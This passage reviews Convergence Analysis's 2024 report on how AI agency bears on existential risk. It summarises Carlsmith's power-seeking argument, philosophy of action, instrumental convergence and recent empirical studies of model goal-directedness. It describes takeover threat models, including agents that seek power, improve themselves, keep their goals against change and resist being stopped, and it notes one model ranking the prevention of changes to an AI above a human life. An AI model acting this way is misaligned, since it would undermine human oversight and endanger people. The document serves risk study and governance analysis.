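# Convergence Analysis on how AI agency shapes existential-risk scenarios

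## The report, its method and the threat it examines

In April 2024 Corin Katzke, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, published *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Katzke examines one proposed route to such a catastrophe, in which people build very capable AI systems that turn out to be agents (loosely, things that pursue goals based on some picture of the world) and gain power that nobody meant them to have.

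The report reviews other people's work, mostly in the philosophy of action and the literature on AI risk. It contains no experiments or probability estimates. Katzke tells readers to treat his own analysis as speculative and repeats the warning before the four scenarios at the end, which he offers as a prompt for further work. The scenarios still include blunt advice, in one case not to build the technology at all.

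Convergence is a small organisation, with nine people and a budget of about $950,000 in 2024. Its money came from individual philanthropists and from grant-makers concerned about existential risk. Katzke wrote for its AI Clarity programme, which serves people who study or shape AI governance. The programme focuses mainly on transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on society would rival that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

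### Planning without a reliable forecast

AI Clarity uses scenario planning, judging strategies against several plausible futures instead of planning for only one. Katzke (2024) argued for this approach in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, published two months before the agency report. The argument begins with the poor record of prediction in AI. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI experts, the answers were so far apart that few of the experts could be near the truth. The answers also changed with the wording of the questions, so averaging them does not help much. Specialist forecasters like to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have turned out one way or the other, but nobody has a base rate for a transition that humanity has never been through.

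The limited track record of AI forecasting looks mixed. The forecasting site Metaculus held a tournament on AI progress in 2019, and one analysis found that its predictions only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic examined a different set of AI questions and reached a more favorable conclusion. Metaculus's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, which is better than guessing, but not by much. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

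The Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament in which domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) had incentives to persuade each other. After months of debate, the two groups were still far apart on the risk of extinction from AI, though Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024) add in *AI Clarity* that both ranked AI above every other cause of extinction. That ranking is not enough to decide how much to give up for safety, which depends on the size of the risk.

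All this supports Katzke's modest conclusion that scenario planning complements forecasting but cannot replace it. Planners would not need probabilities if a strategy worked in every scenario, but most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

The scenarios come from strategic parameters, a term Katzke takes from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas for uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is right. Examples include the time left until TAI and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend). Some parameters are more or less fixed and others are policies that people could change, though one actor may be able to change what is fixed for another. In February, Katzke gave the relationship between general intelligence and agency as an example of a fixed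 parameter. By April he was arguing that developers have some influence over whether their systems become agents, which would make agency partly changeable, at least for them.

A planner chooses parameters and their possible values, and each combination of values is a scenario. Two parameters with two values each give four scenarios. The agency report ends with a two-by-two grid based on whether agency is the default for TAI and whether power-seeking is. The grid is small because the number of combinations grows quickly with more parameters and values. Hua and Belfield used five parameters to study how well EU competition law would remain effective under different courses of AI development. Four had three possible values and the fifth had six, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, far too many to consider one at a time. Kilian and colleagues used fourteen parameters, which gave 15,116,544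 combinations. Katzke estimates that people can reason straightforwardly about at most around four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take.

Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each variable separately, which hides interactions between the variables. For example, a later arrival of advanced AI may look better when timing is considered alone, because it leaves more time to prepare. But if alignment turned out to be easy, advanced AI might do more good than harm, and then an earlier arrival would be better. A small grid shows these interactions. This matters for the agency report because whether AI systems are agents is much more important if agents tend to seek power. However, the grid is imprecise because it treats agency and power-seeking as yes-or-no questions, while Katzke himself holds that both come in degrees.

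### Four kinds of threat

To judge a strategy within a scenario, planners use threat models, which describe a catastrophe and the path that leads to it. Katzke follows earlier classifications and sorts them into four kinds. Intentional threats come from people who misuse AI, for instance to release an artificial pandemic. Structural threats come from competition, as when states in an arms race deploy increasingly dangerous systems because their rivals do. Accidental threats come from complex systems interacting in ways nobody foresaw, as in 2010, when automated share trading set off a trillion-dollar "flash crash". Agentic threats come from AI systems pursuing goals that their operators did not intend.

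Some of the threats under these headings are not existential. A flash crash does not threaten humanity's future, and a large cyberattack does not do so directly, though a smaller disaster might weaken society before a larger one or serve as a warning. Katzke leaves open which threat models are both plausible and existential. In the agency report he concentrates on agentic ones because he thinks they present the clearest existential cases, and perhaps the hardest to avoid.

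Katzke does not argue for that ranking at length. The argument is in his main source, Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that compares a runaway AI agent with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable agent bent on keeping its power would actively work against the people trying to stop it. An AI system with no interest in power can still do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not resist being stopped, so people have a better chance of correcting the problem in time. Carlsmith concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than contamination, since they spread themselves, but adds that they lack the agency and intelligence that worry him. An engineered pandemic therefore falls between contamination and a power-seeking AI agent, and a reader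 could reasonably rank it nearer to the agentic cases than Katzke does.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument covers the years to 2070, and he judges each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. In plain words they are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (science, hacking, military strategy, persuasion and the like), that make and carry out plans, and whose plans draw on an accurate understanding of what gaining or keeping power would do.
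2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build them so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some of the systems in use will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways and with grave results, say more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
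5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, as a person might save money to travel. Carlsmith hypothesizes that power helps with so many goals that capable planners would, by default, have reason to want it.

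In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave the first premise alone about 65%, so his 2021 estimate implies a probability of roughly 8% for the other five premises together if the first is true. Most of his doubt concerned what happens after such systems become possible, which is the part of the argument that Katzke shortens most.

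### From six premises to two

Katzke splits the argument in two. On his reading, the first two premises amount to the claim that TAI will be agentic and strategically aware, and the remaining four to the claim that such systems would end by disempowering humanity. He then makes two assumptions. The system in question is better than humans at all important tasks, where Carlsmith asked only for some. And a system that outdoes the best humans at military, business and political strategy would have an accurate model of power in the real world, so strategic awareness follows from superhuman skill. Whether and when TAI will arrive he leaves to other work. Two claims remain:

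- TAI will be agentic.
- Agentic TAI will seek power.

The assumption about strategic awareness is fairly easy to accept. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans well but models only the board, and it is hard to see how a system with such a narrow model could run a war or a company. The report omits Carlsmith's condition that the system must use what it knows about power when it makes its plans.

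All-round superiority is a much bigger assumption, and Katzke admits that it is "not an innocuous" one. Carlsmith deliberately set his bar low to include systems that fall short of human-level AI or superintelligence. Such a system might be brilliant at hacking but poor at dealing with people. The damage from its bid for power, and whether the bid grew into anything worse, would depend on the system's particular skills and on how people responded. Carlsmith devotes a section to that response, including early warnings and competition for power. Because Katzke assumes superiority in every area, he can also assume that a system that seeks power will get it, and he doesn't need to defend the premises about damage, growth and catastrophe separately. As a result, none of his four scenarios describes a world in which agents are the norm and seek power, but people contain them.

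Reducing the argument to "agentic TAI will seek power" also leaves out the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. That premise explains why competent people might deploy a dangerous system, since it is easier to make and seems to work. Safety research could make the premise less likely by finding better ways to control a system's objectives, capabilities or circumstances. One person might accept the shortened claim because they think power-seeking comes with agency as such, which gives them reason to oppose building agents at all. Another might accept it because they think alignment is hard and developers will fail at it, and be content to wait for better methods.

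A shorter list of premises can still keep misalignment as a condition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also condenses Carlsmith's premises, but limits its claim about power-seeking to systems that are both capable and misaligned. Katzke returns to misalignment when he discusses what goals an advanced agent would be likely to have and how far its designers could choose them, but there it is one consideration among several.

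His two claims raise three questions, which the report addresses in order: what it means for a system to be an agent, what about agency might produce power-seeking, and whether to expect TAI systems to be that kind of agent.

### Reception and later work

The report drew three comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much discussion of AI risk takes place, and none disputed its arguments. One reader praised its clear thinking, someone replied "Thanks!", and the third comment was an automatic summary. The report also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment.

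Bullock and colleagues published AI Clarity's research agenda a few weeks later, on 3 May 2024. They listed the agency report among four completed pieces of work and named two planned ones, on short timelines to TAI and on "theories of victory", or accounts of how humanity might avoid catastrophe. They focused most on the possibility that TAI would arrive within about ten years, because society would then have little time to prepare. They listed no further study devoted to agency, but one of their examples of a broad scenario was TAI in the form of comprehensive AI services, an idea Katzke had discussed in the agency report.

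*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), published in December 2024, is the programme's fullest comparison of strategies. It weighs three: cooperative development under national and international rules, a drive by the United States and its allies to develop advanced AI first, and a global moratorium. It compares them on a grid of different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. The paper also discusses how fast AI would improve in the final stages of development, whether attack would be easier than defence, how quickly the technology would spread, and how far to trust the safety culture of AI companies, but it does not include agency as a parameter.

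The scale of alignment difficulty still includes power-seeking. At the easy end, current methods keep working and misaligned power-seeking never arises by accident. At the impossible end, any superhuman system produced by deep learning develops power-seeking goals, whatever precautions its developers take. Eight months after the agency report, Katzke and his co-authors were thus treating the difficulty of building safe systems as a separate variable, much as Carlsmith had done. This changes their advice. They favour a moratorium when alignment is very hard and TAI is fairly near, but if TAI is more than twenty years away, they favour cooperative development even if alignment is very hard. This advice could not have come from the agency grid, which has no time axis.

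In January and February 2025, Convergence published a paper against an American race to superintelligence, a proposal for a global institution to govern artificial general intelligence, a conference report on AI's economic effects, a study of short timelines, and a book for general readers. Its plans for the rest of that year covered economics, international security, short timelines and public awareness. None of these publications or plans focused on whether advanced AI will be agentic, and neither Katzke nor Convergence appears to have published a sequel to the agency report in 2025 or 2026.

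## What makes a system an agent, and how agents differ

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that use models of the world to plan in pursuit of objectives. He warns that vague ideas like these are among the most likely sources of error in his argument. Katzke agrees, and turns to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

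On the standard theory, an event is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson gave the most influential version in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose someone wants a soda and believes that paying a vending machine will get them one. If that desire and belief cause the person to pay, then paying is an action, and the desire and belief explain it. They would not explain setting the machine on fire, because they give no reason to do that.

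Most philosophers of action now think this leaves something out. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a separate kind of mental state. A person can want a soda all afternoon and sensibly never buy one, perhaps because they are avoiding sugar. But if they intend to buy one, never reconsider and still don't do it, something has gone wrong. Intentions also have inertia, meaning they persist until there is a reason to reconsider them. Meanwhile, they lead to further intentions, such as bringing a wallet. On the belief-desire-intention model, beliefs, desires and earlier intentions produce an intention, which produces the action.

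The model fits Carlsmith's description closely. His models of the world correspond to beliefs, his objectives to desires, and his plans to intentions, since Bratman regards a plan as a large and complex intention. Unlike Davidson's version, the model also allows for an AI system that has an accurate picture of the world and ranks possible outcomes but has no mechanism for committing to a course of action. Katzke would not count such a system as an agent.

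Both versions of the theory have counterexamples. In one well-known kind, a guest at a party wants to distract the others, believes that dropping a glass of wine would do it, and intends to drop one. The plan makes the guest so nervous that the glass slips. The guest's belief, desire and intention caused the glass to fall, but the fall was an accident. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and nobody has found a definition that excludes every such case.

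Katzke leaves the problem unsolved. He follows Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue in *Group Agency* (2011) for preferring theories that help people predict and intervene, even if the theories are incomplete. If agency is a source of risk, Katzke reasons, it is better to call too many things agents than to overlook one. The problem also has little bearing on which systems are agents, since the nervous guest is an agent whether or not dropping the glass was an action. But a definition broad enough to include thermostats doesn't identify which agents are dangerous, so Katzke also needs a way to rank them.

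### Inner structure or predictable behaviour

Davidson and Bratman both assume that a system is an agent because of what goes on inside it. Katzke calls this realism about agency. The main alternative is instrumentalism, which he takes from Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett proposes predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, if the method works reliably and for a wide range of behaviour, the thing is an agent, whatever it is made of. The method must also add something to what people already know. Assuming that a lectern wants to stay in place correctly predicts that it won't move, but people already know that.

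Katzke thinks a strong form of instrumentalism must be wrong because engineers build agents on purpose. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and its designers can interpret the reward function as something like a desire before deploying it. Katzke argues that engineers couldn't design a system to be an agent if they couldn't tell in advance whether Dennett's method would work on it.

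This argument defeats only an extreme position. A glass is fragile because of how it would behave if struck, yet a glassmaker can predict its fragility from the material. Similarly, an instrumentalist can hold that agency consists in predictable behaviour and still expect certain designs to produce it, having seen similar designs before. The reward function example is also weaker than it looks, because the function usually belongs to the training process and the trained system may pursue something else that happened to earn reward. Katzke's practical conclusion still holds, since developers can influence whether their systems become agents as long as design and behaviour are reliably connected. Both sides can accept that connection.

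He finds a weaker claim more plausible: nobody can rule out agency before observing a system's behaviour. People first understood animals, firms and most other agents by treating them as agents, and looked for their inner workings later. Agentic behaviour might likewise appear in advanced AI before anyone understands what produces it.

Researchers can now study a system's behaviour and inner workings together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated small mazes to a goal square. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal, along with plans several steps long, and the model's moves broadly matched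 these findings. A realist hopes for this kind of evidence, although the researchers knew what to look for because they had already described the model as heading for a goal.

Behaviour alone would have been harder to interpret. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer could explain this as a stray desire for keys or as a habit of treating keys as useful, and these explanations would predict different behaviour in a new maze.

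### Groups as agents

Katzke uses groups to show that an account of agency modelled on human minds can apply to other things. According to List (2021), an agent must have states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it should be, and the capacity to act on both. Social scientists often predict what companies and governments will do by attributing such states to them. List argues that when a theory that attributes these states to a group succeeds, we should accept that the group really has them, unless there is a reason not to.

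This matters for AI because an advanced system might consist of many smaller ones. Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many task-specific services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he rejects the assumption that a system of rational AI agents can, should or must be modelled as one agent. He points out that there is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into a single set, and that the agents may compete, as when one proposes a plan and another criticises it.

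Katzke agrees with Drexler that a group of agents need not be an agent itself, but argues that it can be. Departments compete for money inside a company, and parties fight inside a state, but both the company and the state can act as agents. Following List and Pettit, he adds that a group is an agent in its own right to the extent that its attitudes do not reduce easily to those of its members. On that view, the difficulty of combining members' preferences counts in favour of group agency.

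The examples are enough to show that a set of AI systems could form an agent. The additional argument is weaker, because the preferences of a crowd at a railway station are also hard to combine, and the crowd is not an agent. A company, unlike the crowd, has procedures for reaching a decision, recording it and holding its members to it. To judge whether a set of AI systems is an agent, one can look for an equivalent, such as a shared memory or a common plan that the parts follow. Katzke likewise concludes that the answer depends on how the particular set is organised and on the pressures that shaped it.

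### Rationality and complexity

Katzke places agents on two scales to separate harmless ones from dangerous ones. His example of a harmless agent is his dog, which he assumes has no plans to take over the world.

The scale of rationality measures how well an agent lives up to certain standards, and a system that fails them completely is not an agent at all. List and Pettit give three:

- **Attitude to fact:** beliefs should be true.
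- **Attitude to attitude:** beliefs should not contradict one another, and a plan should be possible to carry out and include the steps it needs.
- **Attitude to action:** the agent should do what its beliefs, desires and intentions give it reason to do.

Even by a single standard, an agent can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Suppose an agent has better reason to take the train but intends to drive. If it takes the train without ever reconsidering, it does what best fits its beliefs and desires but fails to follow its own intention.

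Katzke adds a fourth standard, fact to attitude, which measures how far the world comes to match what the agent wants. As a test of individual agents, it confuses rationality with luck and power. Two people with the same beliefs can buy the same kind of lottery ticket, and the one who wins has not reasoned any better. Luck evens out over many tries, but differences in power can persist, so a dictator with absurd beliefs may get more of what they want than a prudent farmer. Katzke suggests that the standard may work best as a test of the other three, which would be good standards if following them tends to help agents reach their goals. This use is more defensible, provided we compare agents with the same resources and opportunities. Otherwise gaining power would make an agent more rational by definition, and the claim that rational agents seek power would be partly circular.

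Rationality cannot be the only scale for agency, because a thermostat would rank near the top. We can describe it as having one belief, about the room's temperature, and one desire, about what that temperature should be. If it measures correctly and switches the heating on and off at the right times, it breaks no rules of rationality. All humans hold false and contradictory beliefs, but nobody would conclude that a thermostat is more of an agent than a human.

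The scale of representational complexity, which measures how rich an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are, accounts for the difference. A thermostat is better described mechanically than in terms of desires. If the room overheats, it is more useful to suspect a loose wire than a new preference. List and Pettit argue that as a system's internal states become richer, its exact beliefs and desires become harder to identify, but its behaviour becomes even harder to explain in any other way. Greater complexity also creates more ways to fail, since each new belief can contradict the others. Other things being equal, there is therefore a trade-off between the two scales. Humans partly make up for this by reasoning, because they can form beliefs about their own beliefs and so notice and correct contradictions.

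Katzke's two scales may be too few. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe each agent by a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. For example, a sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room. Learning and autonomy have no obvious place on Katzke's scales, and both affect how much harm a system could do. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal, separately from its intelligence. They have not yet taken these measurements, but their proposal shows how regulators might limit a system's agency without limiting its intelligence.

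### Clean and messy agents

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) contrasts two ways a system could be goal-directed. In a clean agent, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so in principle one could replace the goal without changing the rest. A messy agent runs on a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in certain situations, and its goals are hard to separate from its abilities.

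Katzke treats these as two ends of a spectrum and argues that a superintelligent system could be messy. Its heuristics might make it superhuman at familiar kinds of task, but it might still fail to take an unfamiliar option, such as seizing power, even if that would serve its goals. This is an important gap in the case for expecting power-seeking, because even a highly capable system won't necessarily do whatever its goals call for.

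However, Katzke conflates cleanness with rationality. Cleanness concerns how a system is built, while rationality concerns how well its attitudes and actions fit together. A clean agent with false beliefs will make bad choices, and a messy one might behave consistently after enough training. An ideal agent also doesn't need a single final goal, although Katzke's picture of the clean extreme suggests that it does. Someone who wants both to stay fit and to eat dessert can consistently trade one against the other. A messy design is therefore a reason to doubt that a system will pursue power consistently, but it doesn't rule that out.

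### The point of critical rationality

An agent might also make itself more rational. Greater rationality helps with almost any goal, so an agent that is already rational enough might see this and try to improve. Katzke calls the level at which this starts R, the "point of critical rationality". Above R, each improvement makes the agent better at finding the next one, and this feedback loop moves it towards ideal rationality. Power-seeking begins at another level, P.

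Suppose that, on an invented scale where ideal rationality is 100, R is 40 and P is 70. Developers build an agent at 50, test it and find no power-seeking. They release it, and it improves itself until it passes 70. To be safe, they needed to stay below 40. Katzke worries about this case because the point of no return comes before any visible danger. If P is instead 30 and R is still 40, an agent at 35 already seeks power but does not try to improve itself, so developers who watched only for self-improvement would miss the power-seeking.

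Katzke says self-improvement requires an agent that can reflect on its own rationality, which a thermostat cannot do and a chess program need not do. The agent also needs an effective way to improve, with enough technical skill and freedom of action to use it. Developers could therefore interrupt self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code and training.

A runaway loop may not follow even when all the conditions hold. Suppose an agent starts at 50, with R still at 40 and P at 70. If the first round of improvement adds 8 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on never total more than 16, so the agent levels off below 66 and never reaches P. If the first round adds 12 points instead, the agent rises to 62, then 68, then 71, crossing P in the third round.

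The loop can stop earlier if another round isn't worth the time and resources it takes. Suppose each round takes time and resources worth 4 points to the agent. It will accept the rounds that add 12 and 6 points and refuse the one that adds 3, stopping at 68. Stopping there is rational. In the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's analysis, power can likewise be useful but not worth what it takes to get. On any scale that ends at ideal rationality, the gains must eventually shrink. The loop leads to power-seeking only if the gains stay worth the time and resources until the agent reaches P, and Katzke gives no evidence about whether they do or where either level lies. Developers could also push a system past P through ordinary training, without self-improvement.

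### Are more capable models cleaner?

By one measure, larger language models have more orderly preferences, but these preferences still shift with the task. The evidence about the models' errors is mixed.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI models' preferences become more ordered as the models get larger. The researchers gave 23 models repeated choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Probes could also predict a model's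 preferences from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is evidence that the models rank outcomes internally, but not that they have a separate goal that could be removed and replaced.

Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked their questions outside any task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, both in a neutral form and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes. The models' rankings of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. When writing a school essay,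 Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when answering the neutral question.

Of the five models, Claude was also the most sensitive to context, and the small Llama-8B was the least. This runs against the idea that more capable models are more consistent agents, but comparing five models from different developers cannot isolate the effect of capability. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a model's preferences stay the same across contexts while its guess about what an essay's reader expects changes.

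An agent can have a consistent ranking and still make little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that random choices give a tower 15 cm high, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. It scores two-thirds. The formula compares a model with its own potential, so it avoids the confusion with power in Katzke's fourth standard. The researchers tested eight models on block-stacking tasks, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks, and estimated their abilities from separate subtasks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only one step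 in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. The scores did not closely follow ability, but these models date from early 2025 or before and are far less capable than those of late 2026.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same each time, and variance, the part that changes. The larger the share of variance, the less the failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, that share rose as the models reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

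The measure is weaker evidence about agency than the Hot Mess paper's title suggests. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, points out that a model that almost never fails would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as coherent. One of the Hot Mess paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and promised a revision. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning: on many questions, a long chain can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering. RobertM also objected that the Hot Mess paper assumes that systems don't deliberately hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein, its senior author, replied that such a system would show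 up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the test gives the system an occasion to act on its hidden goal.

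## Whether agents would seek power

A highly rational agent could have no interest in power. The usual reason to expect agents to seek it is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. In the best-known version, from *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to try to survive, keep their present goals, think better, and acquire better technology and more resources, because these would improve their chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. Even an AI system that only wants to calculate digits of pi could benefit from more computers, and it might see humans as a threat or as raw material.

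Carlsmith adds power itself to the list. Katzke treats everything on the list, except perhaps keeping one's goals, as a form of power, which he understands roughly as having more options. In chess, for example, a queen is more powerful than a bishop because it has more moves. He admits that counting options isn't enough, since a player with few pieces left can still win by cornering the king.

### Useful to have, rational to pursue

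Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims:

- **Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis (CIVT):** having power, technology, resources and so on would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent.
- **Instrumental Convergence Thesis (ICT):** it would probably be rational for such an agent to pursue them.

Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he might well fail. CIVT can therefore be true when ICT is false, and only ICT is about how an agent will behave. Some people reply that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. His answer is less convincing for the risk of failure than for other drawbacks, since a more capable agent would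 presumably fail less often whatever it wanted.

Katzke borrows Gallow's labels but defines them differently. He uses CIVT for the claim that pursuing power would be rational, and ICT for the claim that an agent would actually pursue it. On those definitions, he is right that CIVT implies ICT for an ideally rational agent, since such an agent does what is rational. But his definitions leave out the step from "power would be useful" to "power is worth pursuing", where Gallow's costs and risks come in. Gallow rejects the inference from CIVT to ICT. The different definitions also lead Katzke to present Gallow's results as findings about CIVT, when they concern ICT.

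### Choosing with random desires

Bostrom intends his thesis to apply even when nobody knows what the agent wants. To test it, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random. Each way the world might turn out gets a number for how much Sia would like it. The numbers have the same average for every world and are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount. How much she likes one world says nothing about how much she likes another. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

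expected utility of an act = sum, over all worlds, of (how much Sia likes the world × its probability if she does the act)

A world includes the act that led to it, so Sia can care about how she gets a result. For example, she might prefer to keep calculating pi rather than stop to turn humans into computers.

In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, the odds can differ. In Gallow's illustration, she chooses three acts about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. These odds would arise if, for example, the acts were a certain outcome, a coin toss between two outcomes, and an even lottery over four. Sia may love or hate the certain outcome, but the lottery mixes outcomes she likes with outcomes she doesn't, so its value tends to fall near the middle. The certain act is therefore the most likely to be her favourite, and also the most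 likely to be her least favourite.

The calculation assumes that the values Sia assigns to outcomes follow a bell curve. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for the certain outcome, √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 for the coin toss, and 0.5 for the lottery. An act with a wider spread is more likely to have the highest expected utility.

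Gallow also proves that Sia has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of choosing any given act out of *n*. An act has an even chance of beating each of its *n* − 1 rivals, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the others, so its chance of beating them all is at least 1/2 multiplied by itself once for each rival. For three acts the minimum is 25%, so none of them can be more than 50% likely. For ten acts it is only about 0.2%, so one act could be almost certain.

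Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of choices. She tends to prefer acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day 90% of the time. She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes instead of just one. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

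Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that catastrophe is the default outcome. A bias towards leaving less to chance may even make self-improvement less likely, because its results are hard to predict. A bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives, the bias favours roulette. Killing all humans might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing new decisions on her. An act can be more likely than each alternative but still unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

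However, the prize example shows that the bias towards more choices can be strong. Resources are useful mainly for what they let an agent do later, so the even odds between two one-off acts are weak evidence about acquiring resources. Gallow's better argument is that nobody has shown that the acts people fear would leave Sia with more choices. This argument is more convincing about killing humans than about acquiring resources.

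### Does a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow thinks keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require it. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, so by the second day she no longer wants the wall blue and leaves it unfinished. On their view, she never fails to take the means to a goal while she has it.

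In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one. One of the paper's authors answered that an agent can foresee losing a goal and treat any later failure to achieve it as irrelevant. Such an agent is possible, but the critic is right about agents like Sia, who judges the whole future by her present desires. The author also accepted that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

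### Goals learned from people

Katzke's own argument begins by rejecting the assumption that an agent's desires are random, which Gallow accepted only for the sake of argument. This assumption doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. That thesis is only about which goals are possible, so treating all goals as equally likely also requires assuming that designers have no influence over their systems' goals.

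Katzke expects developers to build systems that pursue the kinds of goals people have. If those systems also learn from data that people produced, human goals will be over-represented in what they learn. Money and status help with many human goals, so power may be useful more often for the goals AI systems are likely to have than for goals picked at random. He adds that Gallow's counterexamples, such as an agent that wants only to die, don't involve typical human goals. But one of them is an ordinary errand, in which an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources. Katzke worries that this goal is hard to specify, since an agent that counts time by the ticks of its owner's watch might destroy the watch.

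At most, the argument from human goals supports CIVT in Gallow's sense. Most people could use more money than they have, but few devote their lives to getting it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
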